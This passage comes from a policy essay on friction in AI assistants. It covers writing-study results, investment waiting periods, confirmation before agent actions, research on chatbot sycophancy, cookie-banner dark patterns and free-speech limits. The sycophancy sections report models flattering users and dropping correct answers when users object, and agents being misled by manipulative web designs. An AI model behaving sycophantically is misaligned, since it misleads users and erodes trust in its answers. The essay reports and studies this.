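| Less is More | The chatbot writes one sentence per turn | Reshaping output | 3.38 | 4.56 |
| Elenchus | The chatbot replies only with questions | Reshaping output | 4.25 | 5.59 |
| No AI | Users write unaided | None | 4.71 | 3.44 |

All six designs were slower than writing without AI. The average paragraph took a little over three minutes with the ordinary chatbot, about four and a half unaided, and between five and six and a half with friction. Participants also found five of the six more work than writing unaided. People who only want a paragraph will not put up with that for long. They can write it themselves, as one participant did when the reply kept disappearing, or switch to a chatbot without the friction.

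The added effort significantly improved recall in five of the six designs. When participants tried to reproduce their paragraphs at the end of the session, their average score, out of 1, was 0.38 for paragraphs written with the ordinary chatbot and 0.88 for those written unaided. Elenchus, the chatbot that only asked questions, produced the largest gain, to about 0.78. The exception was User Echo. Participants drafted an answer first, as in the answer-first version of a forcing function, but the chatbot then gave them finished prose they could copy. Drafting first apparently didn't keep them thinking once they had a complete answer.

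People also adapted to the designs. With Less is More, they sent about six messages per paragraph instead of two, asking for a thesis, then a claim, then an example, which kept them involved in building the argument. With Think Multiplier, one participant reached the word minimum by adding strings of repeated letters, and another pasted the chatbot's earlier text back into the prompt. Both got past the software's existing filter against repetition. This happened in a supervised study lasting about an hour, and someone who faces a word minimum every day has more reason to find a shortcut and can keep using it.

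The study is small, the tasks were short, and Chen and Gero did not measure whether people noticed errors. It is therefore better evidence about deskilling than about wrong answers. A student who remembers an argument and feels responsible for it has probably learned more than one who pasted it in, but may still have repeated a false claim. Participants also wanted different things at different stages, and several asked for friction they could switch on and off. ChatGPT has offered a similar optional feature, Study Mode, since July 2025. An optional mode suits people who have already decided to learn, but it doesn't protect people who don't know they need it.

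### Waiting periods for risky investments

The closest regulatory precedent for a forced delay comes from finance. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority tightened its rules on marketing high-risk investments in 2022 and extended them to cryptoassets in October 2023. When people invested through a firm for the first time, the firm had to warn them by name, ask how they would feel if they lost the money, and make them wait at least 24 hours before going ahead. It also had to give them an appropriateness test to check whether they understood the risks.

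The personal warning is harder to overlook than small print. The wait gives excitement, or pressure from a friend or salesperson, time to fade. The test is the closest of the three to a verification step, because a customer can't pass it just by clicking. The rules were introduced together, so a fall in risky purchases would not show which requirement had caused it. Changes in crypto prices could also explain a fall, since they affect how many people buy. Even rules this specific need supervision: when the regulator reviewed crypto firms' compliance in 2024, it published examples of poor practice as well as good.

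A day's delay is reasonable for a first investment with a firm because customers don't see it often enough to get used to it. They could lose everything they invest and may be unable to reverse the purchase, while most lose little by buying a day later. The delay also gives them time to look up the firm or talk to a relative.

Almost none of this applies to a chat. Someone may ask an assistant dozens of questions in a day, most of them harmless, and often needs one answer before asking the next. A pause of a few seconds adds up across those turns but is too short to consult anyone. Chen and Gero considered long delays for their chatbots and dropped them because a lockout seemed excessive for a short exchange and might feel like a punishment. In medicine, a delay can be dangerous. Winters needed to get to a hospital quickly, and a 24-hour wait for an answer could have made things worse unless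 the assistant sent him to a doctor in the meantime.

### Confirmation before an assistant acts

Delays and verification steps make more sense when an assistant acts for the user, such as by paying a bill, deleting files or sending an email. A wrong answer does no harm until someone acts on it, and that person at least has a chance to notice the error first. When the assistant acts, the user gets that chance only if the software provides it. Large payments and permanent deletions are also fairly rare, damaging if done by mistake and hard to reverse, much like a first investment. A confirmation screen before such an action is therefore easier to justify than a pause before every answer.

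The main risk is approval fatigue, a form of habituation in which people who receive too many requests for permission start approving them without reading. *Who Does What?* mentions a similar problem among physicians, who can become tired of alerts. For example, an assistant might ask for permission 100 times in a week. Five of the requests involve payments or permanent deletions, and one of those five is a mistake. The other 95 are for harmless steps, such as opening a folder. If the assistant asks about every step, the mistake is one request in 100, and the user will probably have stopped reading before it arrives. If it asks only about payments and deletions, the mistake is one in five. A rule that required approval for every action would therefore probably protect people less than a narrower rule, even though it might look stricter.

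Timing and design can help as well. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite brain-imaging research in which people disregarded messages much less at quieter moments than in the middle of a task. In another study they cite, designs that temporarily blocked a risky action made people two to three times as likely to make an informed decision. A shopping assistant could therefore fill the basket without interrupting the user, then stop before payment. Another tool they describe, for blind and low-vision people who use AI to operate websites, pauses when the user's preferences are unclear. Pausing then makes sense even for small purchases, because the user has information that the assistant lacks.

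The confirmation screen should show the actual transaction, including the recipient, the total and any extras, not just the assistant's summary. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite experiments in which manipulative web designs misled AI agents. An agent may accept unwanted travel insurance without recognizing that it is optional, and so leave it out of the summary. If the screen lists the insurance with its price, the user can spot it at once.

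Approving a plan at the start is a weaker safeguard. Participants in Ghosh and colleagues' study often missed errors in plans of only six steps, even after answering questions about the plans, although their assistant only wrote text and no money was at stake. A sound plan can also go wrong later, when the assistant picks the wrong file or a price changes. A plan may help users catch misunderstandings, but approving it should not count as consent to a payment that the assistant had not yet specified.

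For some actions, the delay can come after the user's decision. A firm could keep deleted files for 30 days or hold an email for a minute, so people can undo a mistake without answering another question. This hardly slows anyone down and also helps people who approved without reading. It works less well for payments, which may be impossible to recover once they have left the account. A longer wait might be justified for a large first payment to a new recipient, as it is for a first-time investor, with an exception for urgent payments. A monthly electricity bill would not need the delay.

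Some actions need a check of the content as well as a confirmation. Graciela Dela Torre herself submitted the court filings that Nippon Life is suing over, but an assistant could soon submit filings for its user. Asking "Are you sure you want to file this motion?" would not have revealed that a cited case did not exist. Software could look up every citation in a legal database and refuse to file the motion until the user had dealt with any that were missing. This check would take little effort compared with writing a motion, and the user could not get past it by typing repeated letters, as they could with a word minimum.

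## Counter-arguments and questions in place of answers

An assistant can include reasons for doubt in the answer itself instead of adding a step for the user. It can state the strongest objection to its answer, present several views, ask the user questions first, or pass the answer to a second model for criticism.

According to Nippon Life's complaint, Graciela Dela Torre asked ChatGPT whether her lawyer was gaslighting her when he wrote that nobody could reopen her settled case. The invented replies below show how each design might have answered.

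| Design | What the assistant might have written |
|---|---|
| Objection to its own answer | "The letter does brush aside your concerns. The strongest argument against calling it gaslighting is that a signed settlement usually ends a case, so he may simply be right about the law." |
| Several views | "He may be dismissing you unfairly. He may be right about the law. Or he may be right but have explained it badly." |
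| Questions first | "What did you sign when you settled? Which statement in the letter do you think is false?" |
| Criticism by a second model | First model: "Yes, this looks like gaslighting." Second model: "That answer does not identify anything false in the letter. Ask another lawyer whether the settlement is final." |

An objection or a list of views would have shown Dela Torre her lawyer's side even if she hadn't thought to ask for it. Questions would have helped only if she knew, or could find out, what her settlement meant. A second model takes more computing power, and it may share the first model's mistakes.

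### Sycophancy

All four designs address sycophancy, the tendency of an assistant to agree with its users or flatter them even when they are wrong. It can affect answers about plain facts. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites a 2025 study of medical and mathematical questions in which models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases. In 14.7% of cases, they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one after the user disagreed.

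Sycophancy is harder to measure in personal advice, where there is no answer key. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used other people's judgments instead. It took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, and included only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, 11 models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

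The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their behavior. Those whose chatbot endorsed them rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The experiment had no neutral chatbot and no group without AI, so it can't show whether people would have done better consulting nobody.

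Political opinions show a similar pattern. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye et al., 2025) found in experiments with 3,285 people that short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain. Chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effect, but people considered them highly biased and the sycophantic ones unbiased. A one-sided choice of facts caused the change in views, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable. Providing a fuller set of facts would therefore probably do more to counter this effect than making the chatbot's tone politer or colder.

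The effects of longer use look modest so far. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed personal problems with a chatbot over three weeks. Those with a sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those with a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they did not spend less time with other people.

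The best evidence against alarm comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to an AI before deciding. The AI offered 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, its advice moved people away from that leaning on average and made them somewhat more accurate on tasks with a right answer. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the AI would push people further toward their initial leaning.

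A version prompted to be more sycophantic mostly removed this moderating effect, but did not leave people more polarised than those who had no AI. Sycophancy therefore seems to make advice less useful, but not necessarily worse than no advice. Conlon and Schwardmann also report that the ordinary chatbots in Rathje and colleagues' study had no effect on political attitudes. These results weaken the case for adding objections to every answer, but they do not show what happens in a bitter family dispute, where people have more reason to want someone on their side.

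### What happens when an assistant pushes back

*It makes you think* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Danry and colleagues in which people judged logic better when explanations were phrased as questions rather than statements. Such a question still contains the explanation. For example, "Does a dismissive tone make his legal advice wrong?" points Dela Torre to the weak step in her reasoning, while "What do you think?" leaves her to find it.

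*It Matters How You Say It*, a larger comparison of styles, was less encouraging. Its 98 participants judged whether 40 claims were true and could ask for advice in one of eight styles. Advice raised accuracy from 56% to 72% overall, and direct answers and step-by-step explanations were among the most helpful styles. Socratic questions produced no gain and took people about 18 seconds longer than direct answers. For the claim that Phil Knight founded the shoe company ASICS, the advice identified him as a co-founder of Nike and asked, "How are Nike and ASICS connected?", which teaches little to someone who doesn't already know. In Chen and Gero's experiment, a chatbot that only asked questions did improve recall, but its users were writing down their own opinions, so they could answer the questions.

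Advice that offered competing interpretations did little better. For a claim that the baseball player Ty Cobb was born in Atlanta, the advice included his real birthplace, Narrows, Georgia, followed by questions about whether Narrows was part of Atlanta and whether he might have been born in the country of Georgia. This style didn't significantly improve accuracy, and people ranked it the worst of the eight. One person said it made them "second guess and even more confused". Confidence rose after advice in every style, even those that didn't improve accuracy, so annoyance doesn't show that a person has become more careful.

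The study can't rank the styles reliably. Each style came with only five claims, always the same ones, so some of the differences between styles may come from the claims. Deliberately absurd advice also raised accuracy, but 65% of the claims were false, so anything that made people suspicious would have improved their scores.

Drosos and colleagues tested "provocations", which are short criticisms of an AI's suggestions. They asked 24 people to shortlist either charities to fund or films for a family evening. An AI suggested criteria, and half the participants also saw a criticism of each criterion, up to two sentences long. In interviews, people described rethinking the problem and looking for things they had missed. The overall measures of reflection and trust showed no significant difference between the groups, which is unsurprising with 12 people in each.

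On the questionnaire, people who saw the criticisms were less likely to report having considered that the AI might be wrong, averaging 3.08 on a five-point scale compared with 4.08 for the others. They also felt more secure using the system. These were two items among many, so the differences may be due to chance. But they should worry supporters of this design, because a visible criticism could plausibly reassure people that someone has already checked the answer. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees similarly took a confidence score to mean that the chatbot had verified its answer.

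Most other work on devil's advocates, which argue against whatever the user or group favors, concerns meetings. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which an AI devil's advocate improved a group's risk predictions under certain conditions. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), junior members of a group felt less isolated when an AI also questioned the majority, although the paper warns that too much criticism could overload people and lower satisfaction. That benefit may not extend to someone using a chatbot alone, who has no majority to oppose. Users may also resent an assistant that challenges them. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) predicts difficulties because people are used to helpful assistants, and says users should feel guided rather than interrogated.

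A more basic weakness of presenting several answers is that the right one may be missing. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two candidate answers when it had low confidence. This helped them recognise the model's suggestions when they were right but did not significantly help when they were wrong, and people adopted 61% of the wrong ones.

The most favorable result comes from a test of two models arguing with each other. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. Participants judged whether a claim about the disease was true, questioned AI advisers over three rounds, then judged the claim again. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% when two advisers argued opposite sides, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0%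 when a single adviser argued for a side chosen at random.

This is evidence that hearing both sides can help. But the single adviser was designed to be wrong about half the time, so it is a poor stand-in for a current assistant. Sessions also averaged about 11 minutes, and few people will spend that long on one factual question.

### Should a law require it?

Supporters of a mandate can argue that a fluent, one-sided answer gives people no reason to doubt it. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research suggesting that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called sycophantic chatbots "objective" or "fair". Banners warning users about sycophancy lowered trust but not influence in tests by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, whose paper suggests changing the answers instead, for example by including several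 perspectives. *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) argues that AI should make information easier to get without removing the effort of weighing it, even though users may prefer validation to challenge.

The main argument against a mandate is that it would create false balance. An assistant required to give the other side of every answer would have to argue that vaccines cause autism or that the moon landings were staged. A language model can write a persuasive objection to a true statement, whereas people assigned to play devil's advocate can be less persuasive because they struggle to argue for something they don't believe.

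Counter-arguments can lead people to abandon correct answers. Rahman and colleagues found that when a single adviser argued against someone's correct initial judgment, that person ended up with the wrong answer in 50.7% of sessions. When the initial judgment was wrong and the adviser argued against it, the person corrected it in 74.7%.

A debate is safer because someone also defends the truth. Among participants with mainstream views, about 13% of the judgments that were right at the start became wrong after a debate, and about 43% of those that were wrong became right. Accuracy rose overall because only 64% of the judgments were right at the start. If 90 in 100 had been right, the same rates would have corrected about four judgments and made about twelve wrong. By this rough calculation, a debate does more good than harm only when fewer than about three-quarters of people start with the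 right answer. The rates would surely differ for other questions, but a compulsory counter-argument clearly does more harm when a fact is more settled and more people already know it.

A mandate could avoid this by covering only contested questions, but someone would have to decide which those are. A legislature could classify vaccine safety as contested and the merits of a tax cut as settled. Even an honest list would soon go out of date, and rules that favor one opinion over another are especially hard to defend under US free-speech law. Letting firms decide would only shift the problem to them.

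Limiting the duty to high-stakes questions works better, because lawmakers can name a subject without ruling on who is right. A high-stakes question also need not be controversial. Doctors agree that groin pain after weeks of lying still can mean a blood clot, so Scott Winters needed to know what would make the reassuring answer wrong rather than hear a debate. A rule for medical and legal questions could require the assistant to state the most important fact that would change its advice, such as recent immobility or a signed settlement. This would keep the useful part of a counter-argument without ever requiring the assistant to argue for something false. No trial described here has tested that version, so a regulator would need a trial before making it compulsory.

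Another reply is to make critical answers optional. *It Matters How You Say It* suggests a "reflection mode" that users can turn on, which would respect their choices and avoid annoying everyone else. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, then choose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, mostly because they felt it understood them and was easy to talk to. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering a choice is unlikely to be enough. A reflection mode would still serve many of the 45% who chose otherwise, with little inconvenience to anyone, but the people most attached to agreement would be the least likely to turn it on.

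### A duty to disagree or a ban on flattery

Legislators could ban flattery instead of requiring friction. New York's S9051B will do this for minors' companion chatbots from January 2027. A ban avoids having to decide which questions deserve an objection, but it requires a definition of the banned behavior, and researchers use several. Ibrahim and colleagues list agreeing with false claims, endorsing a user's conduct, supporting a user's political views, and failing to challenge the way a user describes a situation. Banning the last of these would in effect require chatbots to disagree with users.

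Compliments are the easiest part to recognise and probably the least important. Cheng and colleagues varied whether replies were warm or machine-like, and found that the style did not significantly affect how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. An assistant could stop saying "great question" and still tell Dela Torre, in a neutral tone, that her lawyer was gaslighting her.

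The clearest rule would cover questions with known answers and forbid an assistant from abandoning a correct answer just because the user objects. An evaluator can ask 1,000 such questions, respond to each correct answer with "I think that's wrong" and no new evidence, and count how often the assistant abandons its answer. The test also needs cases in which the assistant is wrong and the user offers a valid correction, because otherwise a firm could pass by building an assistant that never changes its answers.

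Personal advice needs a different measure. Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require audits before release, with measures such as their action endorsement rate, which is the number of replies that explicitly approve of what the user did, divided by the number that explicitly approve or explicitly don't. The rate is easy to calculate, but the right level is not obvious. Reddit's readers are not a moral authority, and an assistant that sided against every user would score perfectly on posts where every user was in the wrong. The measure also leaves out neutral replies, which people often read as approval. A regulator could reasonably make firms publish the rate, for disputes where the user was right as well as those where the user was wrong, before setting any limit.

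A duty to disagree is harder to define than either of these rules. "Some people may see this differently" is technically a counter-argument, and a firm could attach it to every answer at almost no cost. To exclude it, the rule would have to require objections that are true, relevant and strong, and for many correct answers no such objection exists. An inspector would also have to judge all three qualities for each answer.

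## How firms responded to cookie-banner and dark-pattern rules

An AI firm required to add friction it does not want has a reason to make it weak. Website owners have been in a similar position since EU law made them ask visitors for permission to track them. The request is a kind of friction because it interrupts visitors to let them choose, and many owners lose advertising income when visitors refuse.

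### What EU law required

Cookies are small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some keep a login or a shopping basket working, while others let advertisers track people from site to site. A 2009 amendment to the EU's ePrivacy Directive required consent for every cookie that is not strictly necessary. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, raised the standard for consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give.

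Neither law prescribed a banner. Sites could comply by not tracking visitors, or by leaving tracking off unless a visitor turned it on in the settings. Few visitors would have turned it on, so most sites asked everyone on arrival, using a banner they designed themselves. The GDPR was closer to a performance standard than a design standard, but there was no agreed test of whether consent was free or informed.

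Sites could nominally inform people with text that nobody would read. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined 680 popular UK sites that used one of the five leading consent tools. The typical site that named its tracking partners listed 315 of them. Where sites described the partners, the descriptions averaged about 8,000 words, or half an hour's reading.

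### How design changed people's answers

The best field evidence comes from *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019), which tested different notices on 82,890 visitors to a German e-commerce site. A notice with equal "Accept" and "Decline" buttons drew a response from 37.1% of visitors when it appeared in the bottom left corner, but from only 2.9% when it was a bar across the top. On phones, 50.8% of visitors clicked "Accept" when it was a highlighted button, compared with 39.2% when it was a plain text link.

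Pre-ticked boxes had a much larger effect. Among visitors who answered a notice listing several categories of cookies, 0.16% accepted every category when the boxes started empty and 83.55% did so when they started ticked. The corresponding rates were 5.59% and 98.84% in data from about 2,000 other sites, supplied by the consent-tool company Cookiebot. These rates are weak evidence of what people want. Of the 61 survey respondents who had clicked a notice, 44 said they did so because it annoyed them, so many were probably accepting whatever made it go away.

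Nouwens and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a browser extension showed 40 people consent pop-ups during their normal browsing. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. The participants were mostly US students, so the size of the effect may not hold elsewhere. But 93% of their interactions never went beyond the first page, and France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, has cited research with the same figure for internet users, according to JURIST's *France watchdog fines Google, Facebook €210M for cookie usage* (2022). A firm that moves an option to a second page can therefore offer it to everyone while few people use it.

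Nouwens and colleagues checked cookie banners on 680 sites against three minimal conditions: consent required a clear action, refusing everything took no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional boxes were pre-ticked. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three. About a third treated something other than a clear action as consent, such as scrolling or visiting the site.

### What enforcement achieved

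In December 2021 the CNIL fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because refusing cookies was harder than accepting them. The firms objected that French law did not say refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and the CNIL replied that its guidelines only explained what free consent meant. The CNIL also gave both firms three months to change their banners or pay €100,000 a day, according to Data Protection Report's *Rejecting cookies should be as easy as accepting cookies* (2022). The article puts the revenue involved at €580 million to €640 million for Google and €550 million to €660 million for Facebook. The fines were well below those sums, although much of the revenue came from people who would have accepted cookies anyway.

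Google redesigned its banner across the EU, and other sites followed. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used web archives to reconstruct banners on 11,364 sites in 30 countries. Among sites that had a banner throughout, the share offering a way to refuse rose from 2.94% in September 2018 to 30.66% in September 2024. In France, 16% more sites complied by March 2022, just after the fines, and another 22% by September. Compliance had not jumped similarly when the CNIL published its recommendation in 2020 or when the grace period ended.

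The French evidence therefore suggests that fines work where advice does not, but across countries, compliance was more closely associated with a regulator publishing guidelines than with the number of cases it brought. In Slovakia, 43% of banners offered refusal even though the country had no recorded cases or guidelines. One author works for the CNIL, and the archives missed about half of all banners. The upward trend is probably real, but the study can't show how much of it regulators caused.

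A visible "reject" button may not stop tracking. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) cites a study of 97,000 EU websites in which 65.4% of those with a reject option still placed analytics or advertising cookies after people refused. In October 2026 the CNIL fined the French retailer Fnac €7 million because its app kept sending data after users refused consent (Rijo, 2026, *CNIL fines Fnac €7m after its app tracked users who refused consent*). The regulator had inspected the app in March 2024, more than two and a half years earlier.

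Newer audits also find sites replacing old tactics with new ones. Singh, Jin and Kim (2026), in *When the Abyss Looks Back*, ran an automated check on 14,000 websites and found consent banners on 838 of the EU sites. Refusing took more clicks than accepting, or was impossible, on 61% of those banners, and 8% asked people to pay to refuse. The software found no way to withdraw consent on 42% of them. The paper's claim that several older tactics have vanished is less convincing. It reports that no banner hid refusal behind a second screen, which is hard to reconcile with the 61% figure.

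France has moved toward prescribing how cookie banners are designed. In July 2026, its highest administrative court upheld a model banner that the CNIL had proposed, according to Musset (2026) in *Vie privée sur Internet*.

### The plan to move choices into the browser

The European Commission proposed a different solution in November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Under Article 88b, people could set their preference once in the browser, and websites would have to obey the signal it sent. An earlier signal, Do Not Track, failed because websites could ignore it. Dimova and colleagues support the proposal because a single technical signal would make banners more uniform and easier to supervise.

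The member states' governments removed the article from their draft in June 2026. *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) attributes the removal to intensive lobbying and names Google and Germany among the article's opponents. In September, 19 campaign groups asked for the article to be restored, according to *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026). The position that governments agreed on October 21 would reduce the number of banners but put no duty on browsers, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) describes the Parliament's political camps as far apart.

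### Turning a vague wrong into a test

Cookie law is part of a wider effort against dark patterns, which are interfaces that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. Steering is hard to prove, so regulators have looked for things they can count.

California's privacy regulations require symmetry in choice: the more private option may not take longer or be more difficult than the less private one. A choice between "Accept All" and "More Information" fails because users can accept with one click but need further steps to decline. For a request to stop the sale of personal data, the regulations count the steps from the click on the opt-out link until the request is complete. The firm's intent is relevant but not decisive, so a regulator can find a violation without proving intent.

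Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act is broader. It bars online platforms from using their interfaces to deceive or manipulate users, or to materially impair users' ability to make free and informed decisions. It lists three practices on which the Commission may issue guidance: making one choice more prominent, asking again after someone has decided, and making a service harder to leave than to join. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly because its paid blue checkmark misled people about which accounts it had verified. The article covers platforms that publish users' content, so it probably does not apply to a private conversation with an AI assistant. It also excludes practices covered by the GDPR.

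In the United States, the largest case concerned subscriptions. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act requires a "simple" way to stop recurring charges but does not define the word. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made it concrete in its 2023 complaint against Amazon, which said people could join the Prime membership program in one or two clicks but needed six clicks, across four pages with fifteen options, to cancel online. Amazon settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for refunds, and admitted no wrongdoing. It also agreed to show a clear button for declining Prime and to let members cancel the same way they joined.

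The FTC also wrote a general "click-to-cancel" rule in 2024, requiring that leaving a subscription be as easy as joining. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, before its main provisions took effect, saying the FTC had skipped a required economic analysis. Bode, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, sees the ruling as part of a campaign to weaken regulators. New York City adopted its own version of the rule in 2026. The Amazon case survived because it rested on the older statute. That law was vague but had a countable test, and it achieved more than the FTC's detailed rule.

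### Counting the clicks

A fair count of steps runs from when the request appears to when the firm has recorded the choice, and includes every click, switch and confirmation in between. To refuse Google's cookies in 2021, for example, a user had to click "Personalize", turn off the settings one by one, and confirm. The table compares that banner with three other interfaces. One of them, Honda's, comes from a 2025 case in which California's privacy agency fined the carmaker $632,500 for the interface and other violations.

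| Interface | Steps the firm preferred | Steps it did not | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google cookie banner, 2021 | 1 to accept | At least 5 to refuse | At least 4 |
| Facebook cookie banner, 2021 | 1 to accept | At least 3 to refuse | At least 2 |
| Honda privacy tool, 2025 | 1 to allow all cookies | 2 to refuse advertising cookies | 1 |
| Amazon Prime, in the FTC's complaint | 1 or 2 to join | 6 to cancel | 4 or 5 |

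Counting clicks misses some obstacles. Refusing Facebook's cookies took three clicks, but the last was on a button labelled "Accept cookies", which is confusing in a way the count doesn't show. A firm can also let people accept or reject with one click but print "Reject" in pale grey. A study of the 500 leading German websites, cited in *Senseful Consense* (2026), found such visual nudging on 86% of those that offered a reject option. Software can measure some of this as well. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) describes a model that estimates how strongly each button stands out.

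A rule that counts the steps in only one visit can also miss the burden of repeated prompts. Suppose a site takes one click to accept or refuse cookies but remembers only acceptance. Someone who visits 20 times in a month and always refuses has to click 20 times, while someone who accepts clicks once. A useful rule would therefore count the steps over a period of normal use.

### Telling protective friction from exploitative friction

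These rules all treat obstruction as an offence, whereas a friction mandate would require it. *Cookiescanner* (2023) lists five categories that researchers use to classify dark patterns, and three of them closely resemble deliberate friction. They are obstruction, which means making a process more difficult (like a compulsory delay), forced action (like a verification step) and nagging (like a break reminder).

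A regulator is unlikely to punish a delay that another law requires. The larger risk is that firms will avoid useful friction that no law requires, or describe a harmful obstacle as protection. Amazon could say that its cancellation pages reminded people of benefits they were about to lose. A friction mandate therefore needs a test that those pages would still fail.

*Senseful Consense* describes dark patterns as benefiting organisations at users' expense, which suggests asking whose interest the obstacle serves. An inspector could check whether the firm makes money when people give up at that point, whether they can easily leave, and what happens to them if they do nothing. For example, people keep their money if they abandon a risky investment during the 24-hour wait, but giving up on a cancellation means they keep paying.

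| Friction | Does the firm profit from it? | Can the user easily leave? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24-hour wait before a first high-risk investment | No, it may lose the sale | Yes, and the money stays put | Protective |
| Confirmation before an assistant makes a payment | Usually not | Yes, by cancelling | Protective |
| Six-click cancellation of a subscription | Yes, charges continue | No | Exploitative |
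| Companion chatbot that pleads when a user says goodbye | Yes, through longer use | Only by ignoring the pressure | Exploitative |
| Delayed answers that subscribers can skip | Yes, if people upgrade | Yes, but without the answer | Firm must show a benefit |

"Easily leave" has to mean that users can easily abandon an action, but must still complete the check to proceed. For example, a user should be able to cancel a payment in one step but should have to see the total before approving it.

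Friction can be profitable for a firm without being exploitative. A shop that asks customers to confirm their address spends less on returned parcels, and its customers avoid delays. A regulator could require firms that profit from friction to show that it prevents mistakes, and could presume good faith when they don't profit. Passing this test would not show that the friction works.

### What carries over to AI assistants

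AI firms have more mixed incentives than ad-funded websites, because a wrong answer about a blood clot, for example, can bring a lawsuit. They will probably accept notices, which may help them in court, and resist features that make people leave or wait. Experience with cookie banners suggests that a mandate will succeed only where regulators check the features firms would rather not build.

Symmetry could apply directly to these features. In a hypothetical assistant, copying an answer takes one click, but checking its source takes three: to open the list of sources, choose a link, and confirm leaving the app. A rule could require that checking the source take no more clicks than copying the answer. If users may turn off a warning about uncertain medical claims, turning it back on should take no more steps, and the assistant should not keep asking them to turn it off.

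Central settings could spare people many of the prompts that lead to habituation. A user could, for example, set a single rule requiring every assistant on their phone to ask before spending more than $50. The failure of Do Not Track suggests such a setting needs legal force, and the dispute over Article 88b suggests large firms may oppose it. A central setting also cannot be used to determine whether a particular answer about groin pain needs a warning, since that depends on the answer's content.

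Regulators also have to target the right firms. Dimova and colleagues found that three suppliers of consent tools held 62% of the market in 2024, but that regulators mostly pursued the websites using the tools. Suppliers did little to make their customers comply, and even among sites using Cookiebot, only 55% of banners had a reject button. Many AI products likewise run on models from a few developers. Requiring those developers to supply working friction by default could affect thousands of apps, but only if the companies that build the apps are not allowed to switch it off.

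Automated audits make such rules cheaper to enforce. In May 2021 the privacy group noyb complained about 500 websites that used the consent tool OneTrust, and 42% had fixed their problems by August. Singh and colleagues turned legal guidelines into rules that software can apply to thousands of sites. Similar software could check whether an assistant shows a source link and how many clicks it takes to open. The Fnac case shows why an audit must also examine what the system does behind the interface, because an assistant could display a "verified" label without having checked anything.

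## Free-speech and other legal limits

Firms can also ask a court to strike down a friction rule. In the United States they would rely mainly on the First Amendment, which restricts laws that force people to convey a message (compelled speech) as well as laws that silence them. Required notices, the friction that legislators choose most often, are the clearest example of compelled speech.

### How courts test a required message

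A law that dictates a message regulates speech by its content, so courts normally apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. If a less restrictive measure would serve the same interest, the government has to use that instead.

Commercial speech, which at its core is speech that proposes a transaction, gets less protection. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary. The Supreme Court applied an even lighter test to required disclosures in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court let Ohio require him to mention the costs. Under *Zauderer*,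 a state may make a business disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the disclosure is reasonably related to a government interest and not unduly burdensome.

The Supreme Court narrowed this exception in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial topic. California also required unlicensed clinics to disclose that they were unlicensed. The Court rejected this notice too, even though it concerned the clinics themselves, because California had shown only a hypothetical need for it and the required 29 words, in as many as 13 languages, could drown out a clinic's own advertisement.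 A legislature that wants the lighter test therefore needs a short message about the firm's own product and evidence of a real problem.

### Cigarette warnings in court

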